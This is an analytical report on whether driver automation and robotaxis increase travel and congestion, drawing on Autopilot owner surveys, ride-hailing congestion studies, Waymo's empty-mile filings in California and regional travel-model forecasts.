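Hardman, Chakraborty and Kohn (2021), in *A Quantitative Investigation into the Impact of Partially Automated Vehicles*, tried to measure the increase in travel. They surveyed Californian owners of plug-in cars in November 2019, including 628 Autopilot users. Of the Autopilot users, 36% reported more long-distance travel and 40% reported more driving in congestion, while local travel hardly changed. The reported increase in congested driving fits van den Berg and Verhoef's prediction that the first AV owners would travel at the peak of rush hour.

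To estimate the extra miles, Hardman and colleagues compared Tesla owners with and without Autopilot, whose cars have about the same running costs and comfort. They used propensity score matching, in which a statistical model estimates how likely each owner is to have Autopilot from characteristics such as age, income, commute, neighbourhood, attitudes and access to free charging. They then matched each owner with two owners from the other group with similar estimated likelihoods, and averaged the differences in mileage.

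Using data from 724 owners, the method estimated that Tesla owners would drive an average of 4,884 more miles a year if they all had Autopilot than if none did (95% confidence interval: 411 to 9,357 miles). For the owners who had Autopilot, the estimated increase is 4,680 miles, but the interval runs from a decrease of 1,125 miles to an increase of 10,485, so the data are consistent with no effect. *Estimating the Impact of Partial Automation on Vehicle Miles Traveled in California* (Hardman, Tal and Chakraborty, 2022) later gave a range of 4,059 to 4,971 miles.

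These estimates cover a single car rather than a household's total driving. Some of the owners Hardman interviewed had moved trips to the Tesla from another car, which raises the Tesla's mileage without increasing the total miles driven.

### Whether high-mileage drivers choose automation

Someone who already drives a lot has more reason to pay for Autopilot. Matching can correct for this only through characteristics the researchers measured, and a wish to take more road trips is hard to measure. Only two of Hardman's 36 interviewees had bought the car because of Autopilot, which is some evidence against this objection. But people who bought a Tesla for long drives would also have the most use for the system.

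Asmussen, Mondal and Bhat, in *Adoption of Partially Automated Vehicle Technology Features*, found the opposite kind of selection in Austin, Texas, where people inclined to drive less were more likely to have partially automated features. Their 2019 survey covered about 1,000 people, according to McCahill (2022) in *Partially automated vehicles increase VMT*, and asked about five features: a backup camera, adaptive cruise control, automatic braking, lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring. They corrected for the selection by modelling people's choice of features together with their mileage. They estimated that a backup camera, adaptive cruise control and automatic braking together add 2,297 miles a year, or 18.9%, compared with 1,547 miles without the correction.

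Some of the Austin results are hard to explain as effects of automation. Cars with all five features, the closest equivalent to Autopilot, showed no significant increase. Asmussen and colleagues suggest that drivers may find so many alerts annoying and turn all the features off. A backup camera alone added 10.6%, although it helps only with reversing. Newer cars are more likely to have cameras, and people tend to drive newer cars more, so the result may partly reflect the car's age.

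The Californian estimate also looks too high. The Austin percentages imply an average of about 12,000 miles a year, and 4,884 extra miles would be about 40% of that. Harb and colleagues found that the Sacramento households, whose chauffeurs did all the driving, increased their VMT by only 33%, excluding empty trips. Relieving people of part of the driving should not increase their travel more than relieving them of all of it. Tesla owners may differ from those households, and they had longer to change their habits, but some of the difference is probably because high-mileage drivers chose Autopilot. An increase of a few per cent to perhaps 20% seems more plausible, although neither study is strong enough to rule out a figure outside that range.

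Extra miles also offset some of the safety benefit. Asmussen and colleagues cite research in which automatic braking halves crashes, and they estimate that it adds 5% to mileage when it is the only feature. Total crashes would then fall by a little over 47% instead of 50%.

### Systems that drive most of a trip

In 2019, Autopilot worked mainly on motorways, and the drivers in the Californian survey used partial automation for less than half of their commuting distance. Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also works on city streets, though the driver still has to supervise it. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) is based on interviews with 17 users, several of whom used the system for at least 90% of their driving.

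Tesla had 1.48 million active subscriptions in the second quarter of 2026, 56% more than a year earlier, according to EVwire (2026). More than 55% of its new cars in North America came with one. Teslarati (2026) reports that owners covered 4.25 billion miles with the system in 2025 and another billion in the first 50 days of 2026. At the 2026 rate, that comes to between 4,900 and 7,700 miles a year per subscription, depending on whether we use the 2026 or the 2025 number of subscribers. The system may therefore do about half of a typical subscriber's driving. (The true share is probably a little lower, because the miles include free trials and the subscription count does not.)

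The system drove these miles, but owners might have driven them anyway. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these owners' total mileage with that of similar drivers. Tesla could make a better comparison than any survey, since it collects data from its cars and could compare each owner's mileage before and after subscribing. Even that could mislead, because someone can subscribe for a single month to make a long trip they had already planned.

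### Congestion in San Francisco

Ride-hailing companies expected to reduce traffic because their customers could share rides, use the service to reach a railway station or give up owning a car. Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, tested this by comparing weekday traffic in San Francisco in 2010, when hardly anyone used ride-hailing, and in 2016, when it made up 15% of vehicle trips within the city.

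For six weeks in autumn 2016, the researchers recorded the positions of available Uber and Lyft cars every five seconds. A car disappeared from the data when its driver accepted a ride and reappeared when the ride ended, so the researchers could reconstruct the trips. They also had GPS speed records for about 1,450 stretches of road at different times of day.

Between 2010 and 2016, San Francisco's population grew by 9% and its number of jobs by 29%. To allow for this growth, Erhardt and colleagues ran the city's travel model, which describes travel in 2010 without ride-hailing, with the population, jobs and roads of 2016. They compared the speeds it predicted with actual speeds, then estimated how much the gap depended on the number of ride-hailing cars on each stretch of road and how often those cars stopped there.

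Between 2010 and 2016, the total time vehicles lost to congestion rose by 62%. Without ride-hailing, it would have risen by 22%. Ride-hailing therefore accounts for about two thirds of the increase, and it made delay in 2016 about a third higher. That is a large effect for 15% of trips, but delay grows faster than traffic, and cars that stop to pick people up can block a lane. About a quarter of ride-hailing miles were driven in the morning and evening peaks.

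The result depends on the travel model accurately estimating 2016 traffic without Uber and Lyft. If something missing from the model, such as growth in deliveries, slowed the same streets at the same times, the method would wrongly attribute that delay to ride-hailing. San Francisco is also unusually dense and has good transit, so the result may not apply to other cities. Erhardt and colleagues cite earlier research with conflicting results, including a study that found ride-hailing reduced congestion.

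Still, this comes much closer to measuring e, the harm to other people, than the surveys or the chauffeur studies do. It counts the delay to every vehicle, including the ride-hailing cars themselves. Erhardt and colleagues did not estimate what the rides were worth to the passengers, so their study does not show whether e was larger than d.

### Miles without a passenger

Alejandro Henao, then a doctoral student at the University of Colorado Denver, signed up to drive for Uber and Lyft in autumn 2016 and recorded his mileage. *Impacts of Ridesourcing on VMT, Parking Demand, Transportation Equity, and Travel Behavior* (Henao, Marshall and Janson, 2019) analyses 416 of these rides and surveys of 311 passengers. Of the 4,951 miles he drove, 40.8% were without a passenger. The average ride carried 1.4 passengers, but the average over all miles was 0.8, less than if each passenger had driven alone.

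Henao and colleagues also asked passengers how they would have travelled without ride-hailing. Of the 311 passengers, 82 said they would have driven. About a third would have walked, cycled or taken transit, according to CPR's *Two Ways Uber and Lyft Are Clogging Denver Area Streets* (2017). Combining these answers with the empty miles, Henao and colleagues estimated that ride-hailing increased VMT by 83.5%. According to CU Denver's *Ride-hailing increases vehicle miles traveled* (2018), this percentage applies to the miles that cars travel for ride-hailing passengers, not to all traffic in the city.

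One driver's mileage depends on where they live and wait for customers, so the Denver figure may not be typical even of Denver. Estimates for other cities vary widely. Erhardt and colleagues give 20% for San Francisco and cite about 50% for New York. The San Francisco figure leaves out drivers' commutes, and 70% of the drivers lived outside the city. *Ride-Hailing Drastically Increases Vehicle Miles Traveled* (Brasuell, 2021) reports an analysis by Schaller Consulting in which empty driving reached 48% of the average driver's mileage in some cities.

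### Buses and trains

Public transit loses riders to ride-hailing, but it can also gain some. In the surveys that Erhardt and colleagues cite, 43% to 61% of ride-hailing trips replaced transit, walking or cycling, or would not have happened at all. Other research found that a small share of travellers use ride-hailing to reach regional transit.

In San Francisco, rail ridership grew substantially between 2010 and 2016 while bus ridership did not. Erhardt and colleagues consider this consistent with research suggesting that ride-hailing complements trains and competes with buses. This is plausible because the traffic that ride-hailing adds slows buses but not trains on their own tracks. Since the city had 29% more jobs, flat bus ridership also means that buses carried a smaller share of its travel. But these trends don't show what caused the changes. Growth in city-centre jobs could have raised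 rail ridership without ride-hailing.

The surveys also do not show how many riders transit lost. Even if a third of ride-hailing passengers would otherwise have walked, cycled or taken the bus, a transit system with many riders and few ride-hailing trips might lose only 1% or 2% of its riders. The death spiral in Naumov and colleagues' model requires losses large enough to make the operator cut services, so the evidence from ride-hailing shows only the first step, in which some riders leave transit.

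Nor did people in San Francisco give up their cars. The average household had 1.08 cars in 2010 and 1.10 in 2016.

### Why pooling did not cut traffic

Uber and Lyft both offered cheaper rides to customers willing to share with strangers. Erhardt and colleagues had no figure for San Francisco, but elsewhere 13% to 20% of rides were booked this way, and some of those never picked up a second customer. This was not enough sharing to offset the traffic the services added.

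A ride-hailing car that runs empty for 20% of its miles drives 1.25 miles for every mile with a customer. If every customer would otherwise have driven alone over the same distance, the car must carry an average of 1.25 customers on its occupied miles to avoid adding traffic. That requires 40% of customers to share in pairs, twice the share of miles driven empty. The table applies the same calculation to all three cities.

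| City | Miles without a passenger | Customers per occupied mile to break even | Share of customers who must ride in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 20% | 1.25 | 40% |
| Denver | 41% | 1.69 | 82% |
| New York | 50% | 2.00 | 100% |

If 20% of customers shared and the company found a partner for each of them, the average would be 1.11 customers per ride, below the break-even point even in San Francisco. Detours to pick up the second customer would increase the shortfall.

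Many ride-hailing customers would not otherwise have driven, which raises the number of passengers per car needed to avoid adding traffic. If a third of Denver's customers would have added no car to the road, ride-hailing would have increased traffic there even if everyone had ridden in pairs, unless sharing also reduced the miles driven without passengers. Pooling can cut traffic only if it attracts people who would otherwise drive, and most of them have less reason than other customers to accept a stranger and a detour.

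### How far the comparison carries to driverless cars

Henao earned an average of $15.57 an hour before expenses and between $5.72 and $10.46 after them, so the driver's time accounted for 37% to 67% of gross earnings. A robotaxi operator would save that money but have to pay for the automation. If fares fell by a third, the New York taxi elasticity of -0.22 would imply only about 7% more rides. However, that elasticity describes people who already pay taxi fares. A robotaxi that cost little more than running a car could attract people who never consider a taxi today, and ride-hailing would then be a poor guide to how much they would travel.

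Waiting for a customer takes up a human driver's time, which gives them a reason to drive towards busier streets. A robotaxi can park and wait at little cost, and one company can send the nearest car instead of leaving drivers to compete. Both should reduce empty miles. But with no driver to pay, it is also cheaper to send a car across town for the next customer, or to keep extra cars circulating to shorten waits. Records from robotaxi fleets are a better guide to the net effect than data on human drivers.

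A car with Autopilot cannot go anywhere without a licensed driver in it, so studies of Autopilot owners miss all travel by people who cannot drive, as well as the empty trips that made up nearly half of the extra miles in Sacramento. Ride-hailing includes both, but passengers' fares have to cover the empty miles as well as the occupied ones, whereas the owner of a private AV would pay only about $0.30 a mile to send it home. Parking trouble was one of the main reasons Henao's passengers chose not to drive, so the people who use ride-hailing now might be among those most tempted to send their own car to park somewhere cheaper.

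**Comfort.** Drivers using Autopilot have to watch the road, which should limit what else they can do during the journey. But 11 of Hardman's 36 interviewees used their phones while it was on, and three had fallen asleep, both against the rules. Their travel may therefore be more like travel in a driverless car than Tesla's instructions suggest. Ride-hailing passengers can sleep, but a stranger is driving, which also made some of the Sacramento participants uncomfortable.

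Partly automated cars and ride-hailing also add their miles in different places. Much of the extra travel that Autopilot users report is long trips, and some of it replaces flights. A mile on an empty motorway delays almost nobody. Ride-hailing cars in San Francisco were most active in the city centre, where the roads were already slow. Driverless cars could add both kinds of miles, and the harm to other people would depend heavily on the mix.

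## What robotaxi records show

California requires robotaxi companies to report how far their cars drive with and without passengers, which allows a rough comparison of their empty miles with those of human-driven ride-hailing cars. Between August 2023 and September 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove about 45% of their miles without passengers, compared with 41% for Henao when he drove for Uber and Lyft in Denver.

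### The size of the service

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By late October it covered 15 metropolitan areas with 4,000 to 4,500 cars (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*) and was adding nearly 250 square miles of territory within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

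Waymo says little about how many cars it has in each place. Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, according to Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* ("4 million rides a month?"). These estimates put more than half of the fleet in California. Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to unnamed people familiar with the plans cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026).

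Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, 50% more than a year earlier. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) takes this figure from the company's reports to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). In August the CPUC had approved an expansion to 18 counties. San Diego's transit agency was among those that protested against it, according to a letter from the CPUC (2026).

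The CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* lists the companies that file. For April to June 2026, Waymo was the only one in the full deployment programme, while Nuro, Tensor, WeRide and Zoox filed under a pilot programme. Amazon's Zoox gave 13,386 rides in June, about 1% of Waymo's total, according to Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the filings. Tesla is not on the list, so its rides are missing from these data. Driverless taxis also operate in Wuhan and elsewhere in China, but the California filings are unusually useful because they separate empty miles from occupied ones. The United States has no national rule requiring companies to report mileage.

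Even Waymo accounts for a tiny share of total traffic. Sam Schwartz, who founded the transportation research programme at Hunter College in New York, told Streetsblog NYC that Waymo had driven about 200 million miles in six years, while Americans drove almost 20 trillion. Waymo's share was therefore about a thousandth of one per cent. The records can show how many miles a robotaxi drives to deliver a ride, but the fleets are still too small for their effect on a region's traffic to be visible.

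### Three kinds of miles

Companies report their miles in three periods. In period 1, a car has no ride assigned and is waiting for a request or driving to where one is likely. Period 2 is the drive to a customer who has booked, and period 3 is the ride itself. Suppose a car drops someone off, drives 2 miles to a busier neighbourhood, receives a request from a mile away and takes the new customer 4 miles. It has driven 7 miles, 3 of them empty. If it had parked after the drop-off instead, it would have added no miles in period 1.

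The totals cover passenger service only. In 2022, Waymo corrected an early report that had included testing and rides for its employees. The cars' total mileage is therefore higher than the filed totals, particularly where Waymo is preparing to open a new area.

*Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, May 2026) analyses the filings from August 2023, when Waymo started its full commercial service in San Francisco, to December 2025. In those 29 months, Waymo's cars in California made 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles, with a passenger on board for 53.6% of those miles. That share was 36% in the first month, rose as the service grew and levelled off at 55% to 57% from the middle of 2025. Empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8. The average wait between passengers was about 18 minutes by the end of 2025, compared with 28.6 minutes over the whole period.

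In the monthly data from Platform Aeronaut, nearly all of the fall in empty miles per trip came in the first few months, rather than steadily as the fleet grew. The table is calculated from those data, except for its last row, which uses Hubbard's figures.

| | Waiting or repositioning (period 1) | Driving to the customer (period 2) | With a passenger (period 3) | Empty miles per ride | Occupied miles per ride |
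|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 32% | 20% | 48% | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| December 2024 | 38% | 13% | 49% | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| December 2025 | 31% | 12% | 57% | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| April–June 2026 | 26% | 15% | 59% | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| July–September 2026 | 33% | 15% | 52% | 3.9 | 4.3 |

Waymo gave 17 times as many rides in December 2025 as in December 2023, but its cars still drove 2.9 empty miles per ride. The share of miles driven with passengers rose because rides got longer, which Abdelhalim attributes to expansion into the suburbs and the start of motorway service. Total driving per ride also rose, from 5.6 to 6.7 miles.

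In theory, a larger fleet with more customers should drive less to reach each one, because the nearest car is closer. Waymo's pick-up distance fell slightly, from 1.1 miles in December 2023 to 1.0 in the second quarter of 2026. But Waymo was also expanding its territory, so its cars and customers may not have become much denser.

In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo gave 3% fewer rides than in the second but drove 18% more miles. About 4.4 million of the 5.2 million additional miles were empty. Waymo drove 3.9 empty miles per ride, more than in any month from December 2023 to June 2026. Hubbard suggests this may be because the fleet grew faster than demand over a weak summer, Waymo was positioning cars for new areas, or it spread its cars less efficiently while returning to motorways after a pause of more than two months.

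If the motorway pause was the main reason, the share of empty miles should fall again. If the main reason was that the fleet grew faster than demand, the share may stay high for longer, because the company plans to go from 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months and will probably have cars on the road before it has customers for them. One quarter of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

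The cars are also fairly empty when they have customers. Abdelhalim calculated an average of 1.4 passengers per trip. Since the cars had passengers for a little over half of their miles, the fleet carried about 0.75 people for each mile it drove, close to the 0.8 that Henao recorded in Denver. The passenger counts are less reliable than the mileage. Passengers per trip jumped from 1.26 in March 2026 to 1.56 in April, which looks more like a change in how Waymo counts than in how people travel.

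### Robotaxis compared with Uber and Lyft in New York

Fully driverless taxis do not yet operate in New York. In July 2026, Open Plans and Schwartz's programme at Hunter College published an estimate of what would happen if they did. Open Plans is an advocacy group that wants less driving in the city, and its *Robotaxis in NYC* questions whether robotaxis belong there at all. But the mileage figures come from public records, so others can check them.

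The study used Waymo's record in California. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* puts Waymo's total driving at 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 1.49 for Uber and Lyft in New York. That means 0.71 empty miles per occupied mile for Waymo and 0.49 for Uber and Lyft. If Waymo's cars replaced Uber and Lyft rides one for one, total mileage on those rides would rise by 14.8%. (Streetsblog NYC, which shares a parent company with Open Plans, describes 14.8% as the difference in empty driving. Empty driving alone is 45% higher.)

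Abdelhalim found that 53.6% of miles were occupied, which works out to 0.87 empty miles per occupied mile (46.4 ÷ 53.6). The 0.71 corresponds to a higher occupied share, 58.5%. Abdelhalim's average goes back to the first months of the service, when the cars were mostly empty. The 0.71 matches the ratio for March 2026, the latest month that companies had been due to report when the New York study came out. The match could be a coincidence, but if the study used a recent month, that would explain the gap.

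The comparison depends on the months used. With Abdelhalim's average, Waymo would drive 25% more than Uber and Lyft for each occupied mile. With data from the third quarter of 2026, it would drive 29% more, about twice the difference in the New York study.

The study also compares robotaxis in California with human drivers in New York. *Waymo Speaks* (Fleisher 2026), a reply from Waymo's policy research manager, objects that this treats the two places as similarly dense, when the next passenger is usually closer in a denser city. The objection is fair. According to the filings, for every occupied mile in March 2026, Waymo's cars drove 0.25 miles to pick up customers and 0.46 miles while waiting or repositioning. Even if New York's density halved the pickup distance, the total would fall only from 0.71 to 0.58, still above the 0.49 for Uber and Lyft. To match them, Waymo would also have to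 drive less between bookings. Density would probably help there too, since bookings would come more often, but where the cars can park may matter more.

Fleisher says that about 40% of ride-hailing miles are empty and that the figure generally holds for robotaxis. If so, automation has so far made little difference to empty driving. Human drivers can do better in the right conditions, as in New York, where about a third of miles are empty.

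Waymo's spokesman, Ethan Teicher, told Streetsblog NYC that the company's empty driving was "decreasing over time" and that Waymo would not replace New York's whole fleet. Empty driving did decrease over the three quarters to June 2026, but not in the next quarter. Waymo had more than 3,500 cars nationwide when he spoke, while New York alone has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. Replacing only part of the fleet would limit the total harm, but it would not change how much traffic each ride causes. In the study's scenario of 2,000 robotaxis that take no trips from existing taxis, the city would gain 293,800 vehicle miles a day.

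### Waiting at the curb

Between rides, a robotaxi can park, return to a depot or keep driving. The New York study estimated that robotaxis in California are parked for 58% of their waiting time, and that each percentage-point drop in that share would raise empty miles by 1.5%. If they could park for only 33% of the time, empty miles would rise by 37%. Curb space in New York is scarce, so Open Plans expects many robotaxis to circle. A 37% rise would take California's 0.71 empty miles per occupied mile to 0.97, twice the figure for Uber and Lyft.

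Researchers at UC Irvine, UC Berkeley and Ajou University tested the more extreme case of a complete ban on waiting at the curb. They simulated 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco, with and without the ban. Accounts of the result disagree. Hubbard (2026) introduces the study in *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma* by saying that allowing the cars to wait cut the fleet's mileage by nearly 60%. In the interview that follows, Michael Hyland, one of the researchers, says the ban increased total mileage by 60%.

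These are very different claims. If a ban raises mileage by 60%, from 100 to 160, then permission lowers it by only 37.5%, from 160 to 100. The published numbers support Hyland. Under the ban, the simulated fleet drove 564,650 kilometres a day. Autofleet, whose software ran the simulation, and Streetsblog SF's *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo* (2026) both put the increase at more than 200,000 kilometres. A 60% increase would be about 212,000 kilometres, from about 353,000 without the ban. If permission had cut mileage by 60%, the difference would have been about 339,000.

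Fleisher gives a third version, in which waiting at the curb cut empty miles by more than 60%. This figure is compatible with Hyland's because it leaves out miles with passengers, which stay the same. Both would be true if about 40% of the fleet's miles were empty with curb waiting and a little over 60% without it. The 40% share is close to Waymo's actual share in the second quarter of 2026, which suggests the simulation is reasonably realistic about ordinary operations.

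The ban is the less realistic part. Hyland explains that when a simulated car has nowhere to wait, the software sends it on short "fake" trips around the areas where it expects demand. A real company pays for every mile, so it might keep fewer cars on the road at quiet times or rent more parking. The simulated cars were also much busier than real ones, with each serving 40 rides a day. Waymo's California cars averaged no more than about 21 in the third quarter, based on Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet. Real cars spend longer waiting, so a ban could affect them more unless the company withdrew some from service.

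A narrower rule, which banned waiting only in residential areas and at metered spaces, raised empty travel by much less, 5.4%, according to Autofleet. The simulation did not model congestion, so it does not estimate how much the circling cars would slow other traffic, but Hyland expects the effect to be worst in already congested places.

Waymo, which wants cities to let its cars wait at the curb, approached the universities about the study and helped to design the experiments. Hyland says that the researchers made the final choices and that Waymo supplied no data beyond the rough size of its fleet, which was already public. Autofleet reports that Waymo did provide data. Hyland's account is more credible, since he helped to run the study and names the companies that supplied the parking and trip data. As he says, the direction of the result was never in doubt. Waymo's involvement matters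 more for the choice of question. San Francisco already allows robotaxis to wait in ordinary parking spaces, as Chris Kucera, a local transport advocate, points out in the Streetsblog SF article. The 60% therefore measures the effect of a ban that the city does not have, and is little guide to what Waymo would save if it were given reserved spaces.

### What the rides replace

A robotaxi passenger who would otherwise have taken the bus adds the whole ride to traffic, plus the empty miles driven before it. Empty miles would matter less if every passenger would otherwise have taken an Uber that drove just as many. The table shows the effect of 100 occupied Waymo miles, which took about 170 total miles of driving in the second quarter of 2026 and 192 in the third.

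| What the passenger would otherwise have done | Miles that vehicles would have driven | Added by Waymo, April–June 2026 | Added by Waymo, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken an Uber or Lyft with 40% of its miles empty | 167 | 3 | 25 |
| Taken an Uber or Lyft in New York | 149 | 21 | 43 |
| Driven their own car | 100 | 70 | 92 |
| Taken transit, walked, cycled or stayed at home | 0 | 170 | 192 |

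(The table assumes that the bus would have run anyway and that someone who drives their own car finds parking immediately.)

In every row Waymo adds traffic, because its cars drive more miles per passenger than any of the alternatives. How much it adds depends almost entirely on how many passengers fall in the bottom row. The added cost to other road users also depends on what the ride replaces. A typical ride in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.25 miles long and took about 8.2 miles of driving. At the U.S. Department of Transportation's average congestion cost of 12 cents a mile, it cost other road users about 98 cents. The same journey would have cost them 51 cents if the passenger had driven their own car, and nothing if the passenger had taken a train. In central San Francisco at rush hour, the costs for both the Waymo ride and the private car would probably be much higher.

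The best evidence on the top rows comes from Austin and Atlanta, where customers book Waymo's cars through Uber. Someone who opens the Uber app and gets a Waymo would almost certainly have had a human driver otherwise, so most of those rides probably belong in the first row, at least while prices and waiting times are similar. Bloomberg estimates that more than 500 of Waymo's cars, about a seventh of its fleet, are in these two cities.

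In California, where customers use Waymo's own app, it is harder to tell. The filings include trips, miles, waiting times and passengers, but the CPUC does not require companies to ask passengers how they would otherwise have travelled. The closest substitute is earlier research on human-driven ride-hailing, cited by Erhardt and colleagues, in which 43% to 61% of trips replaced transit, walking or cycling, or would not otherwise have happened. If the same were true of half of Waymo's passengers, and the other half would have taken an Uber with 40% of its miles empty, 100 occupied miles in a Waymo would replace 83 miles of other driving and add a net 87 to 109 miles, roughly doubling the traffic these passengers cause. This is only a guess, because Waymo's passengers may differ from Uber's, some of whom have now switched to Waymo.

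Transit ridership data cannot fill the gap yet. Waymo carried roughly 70,000 passengers a day in California in September 2026, assuming 1.4 per ride. Even if a third of them would otherwise have taken a bus or train, agencies across the Bay Area and Los Angeles would have lost only about 24,000 trips a day between them. A third is a high estimate, because in Denver that share included walking and cycling as well. Changes in office work, fares and timetables could easily hide a loss of this size. It might be visible on particular routes, but researchers would need the number of robotaxi trips in each census tract to compare bus ridership where robotaxis are busy with ridership where they are rare, and Waymo redacts those numbers.

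Interruptions in Waymo's service could also help show which kinds of travel robotaxis replace. In June 2025, Waymo suspended service in Los Angeles during civil unrest, and its rides in California fell by a third from the month before. In 2026, it stayed off motorways for more than two months. If Uber and Lyft rides rose in the affected areas during these interruptions while transit use did not, that would suggest that robotaxis mostly replace ride-hailing. The motorway pause would be the better test, because unrest changes how everyone travels. Either test would need Uber's and Lyft's ride counts for the same weeks and places.

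The social-mobility dilemma depends heavily on trips that people would not otherwise have made, but these are the hardest to count because they appear in no earlier record. A teenager who takes a robotaxi to see a friend and an office worker who takes one for six blocks instead of walking add similar vehicle mileage for each mile they ride, but the teenager may gain far more from the trip. The two trips look the same in the filings. The only data on passengers' needs are how many people requested wheelchair-accessible vehicles and how many of those requests went unmet, which leaves out people who cannot drive for other reasons, such as poor eyesight.

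Robotaxi records are also a weak guide to how many empty miles private AVs would drive. After a ride, a fleet can use the car for another customer nearby, while a private car usually has to come back for the same person.

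## Forecasts from simulations and pooled estimates

Waymo's reports cover only a few thousand cars. To estimate what would happen if most of a region's cars drove themselves, planners turn to the computer models they already use to test plans for new roads and railways. These models can account for congestion, which surveys and the chauffeur experiments could not. When thousands of simulated commuters decide to drive further, the roads fill up and everyone's trip gets slower.

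### How a regional travel model works

A typical model starts with an artificial population whose households resemble the real ones. California's version covers every resident's travel on a typical weekday in term time, according to *California Statewide Travel Demand Model (CSTDM)* by Caltrans, the state's transport department. It divides the state into 5,454 zones and simulates each person's day. It first determines whether the person has a driving licence, how many cars the household owns and where the person works or studies. Then it selects the day's outings, the main destination of each, the means of transport and any stops on the way. A separate part handles trips of more than 100 miles, which people can also make by plane. Finally, the model puts all the cars and lorries on the roads and calculates how long each trip takes in the resulting traffic.

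At each step, the model gives each option a score, much like those in the stated-preference surveys, and turns the scores into probabilities. With two options, the odds of choosing one over the other are e (about 2.72) raised to the difference between their scores.

Suppose commuters can either drive for 40 minutes, paying $6 to run the car and $10 to park, or ride a train for 50 minutes at a fare of $6. Each minute lowers an option's score by 0.05 and each dollar by 0.15, so saving an hour is worth $20. The car scores −4.4 and the train −3.4, which makes the train 2.72 times as popular, and 27% of the commuters drive. If automation halves the penalty for each minute in the car, both options score −3.4 and half of the commuters drive.

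The extra cars then slow traffic. If the drive took 50 minutes, the car's score would fall to −3.65 and only 44% would drive, but with fewer cars the trip would take less than 50 minutes. The model repeats the calculation until the travel times people expect match those their choices produce. The result is a kind of equilibrium, so a travel model forecasts what happens when people do not coordinate.

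Modellers represent automation by adjusting models built for human drivers. They lower the weight on time spent in a car, raise road capacity, cut the cost of running or parking a car, and let people without a licence travel alone. They may also change how many cars households own. Empty trips are the hardest to represent. Every car trip in the surveys behind these models had a driver, so modellers usually have to add empty trips separately.

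### A forecast for California

Circella, Jaller and colleagues (2021), in *Emissions Impact of Connected and Automated Vehicle Deployment in California*, used the state's model to forecast travel in 2050. In the forecast without AVs, California has 53 million people, whose cars travel 1.14 billion miles a day. They compared this with scenarios in which at least three quarters of cars are AVs. For the AV scenarios, they halved the value of travel time in cars, raised the capacity of most roads by 50%, lowered the capacity of ramps by 20% and cut the cost of parking by 25%. They also gave everyone aged 12 or over a driving licence, to represent being able to ride alone.

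The scenarios differ in running cost per mile, which was 20 cents without AVs, and in whether people share vehicles. The table shows the change in the miles that cars travel.

| Scenario | Running cost per mile | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AVs | 15 cents | +4.9% | +41.7% |
| Private AVs with a road charge | 30 cents | −20.5% | +6.7% |
| Shared AVs | 15 cents | +3.0% | +37.2% |
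| Shared AVs with a road charge | 30 cents | −20.6% | +4.0% |

The lower estimates leave out most new travel, because the model bases the number of trips mainly on household characteristics and where people live and work. With private AVs, total trips rose by only 1.7%. For the higher estimate, Circella and colleagues therefore added 15% to trips by every means of transport, and then another 15% to 20% to car trips under 100 miles to represent cars driving empty. With the midpoint of that range, 1.049 × 1.15 × 1.175 = 1.417, so nearly all of the difference between 4.9% and 41.7% comes from percentages that the researchers chose, not ones the model predicted. Both percentages are smaller than the corresponding increases among the chauffeured households in Sacramento, so they are not unreasonably high.

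The model's contribution is to predict the effect on traffic. Dividing miles by hours gives an average speed of 39.5 miles an hour without AVs. With private AVs, the average rises to 41.8 in the lower estimate but falls to 38.4 in the higher one, even though most roads can carry 50% more cars than before.

The two private-AV scenarios differ only in running cost. Raising it from 15 to 30 cents per mile turns a 4.9% rise in car miles into a 20.5% fall. At 30 cents, people in the model still make 2% more car trips than in the forecast without AVs, but they choose nearer destinations, so the average car trip falls from roughly 8.5 miles to 6.4. A charge on driving could therefore reduce traffic in this model, but local transit would still lose 18% of its trips, compared with 32% at 15 cents.

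Doubling the running cost in the model cuts car miles by 24%, an elasticity of about −0.4. Fuel is a little over half of that cost, so the elasticity with respect to fuel price is about −0.22, within the long-run range that Rodier gives. The model's response to cost therefore looks reasonable.

The model's response to time seems implausible. At an elasticity of −0.4, cutting the running cost from 20 cents to 15 would alone add about 12% to car miles. Yet the model forecasts an increase of only 4.9% with private AVs, even though that scenario also includes more comfortable travel, faster roads, cheaper parking and 12-year-olds riding alone. Unless people respond much less to a price cut than to a price rise, these other changes together must have reduced driving, which is hard to believe. Circella and colleagues suspect that the model is too sensitive to the cost of travel and not sensitive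 enough to time and comfort. If so, it underestimates how much traffic AVs would add and overestimates how much a charge would remove. This weakness matters for the social-mobility dilemma because relief from driving is the main reason to expect more travel.

**Shared AVs.** The model has only one type of car and cannot simulate a fleet, so Circella and colleagues adjusted its output by moving 10% of solo car trips and 40% of transit trips into cars carrying two or more people. Pooling solo drivers reduces traffic, but moving transit riders into cars adds to it, so the net result is only slightly better than with private AVs.

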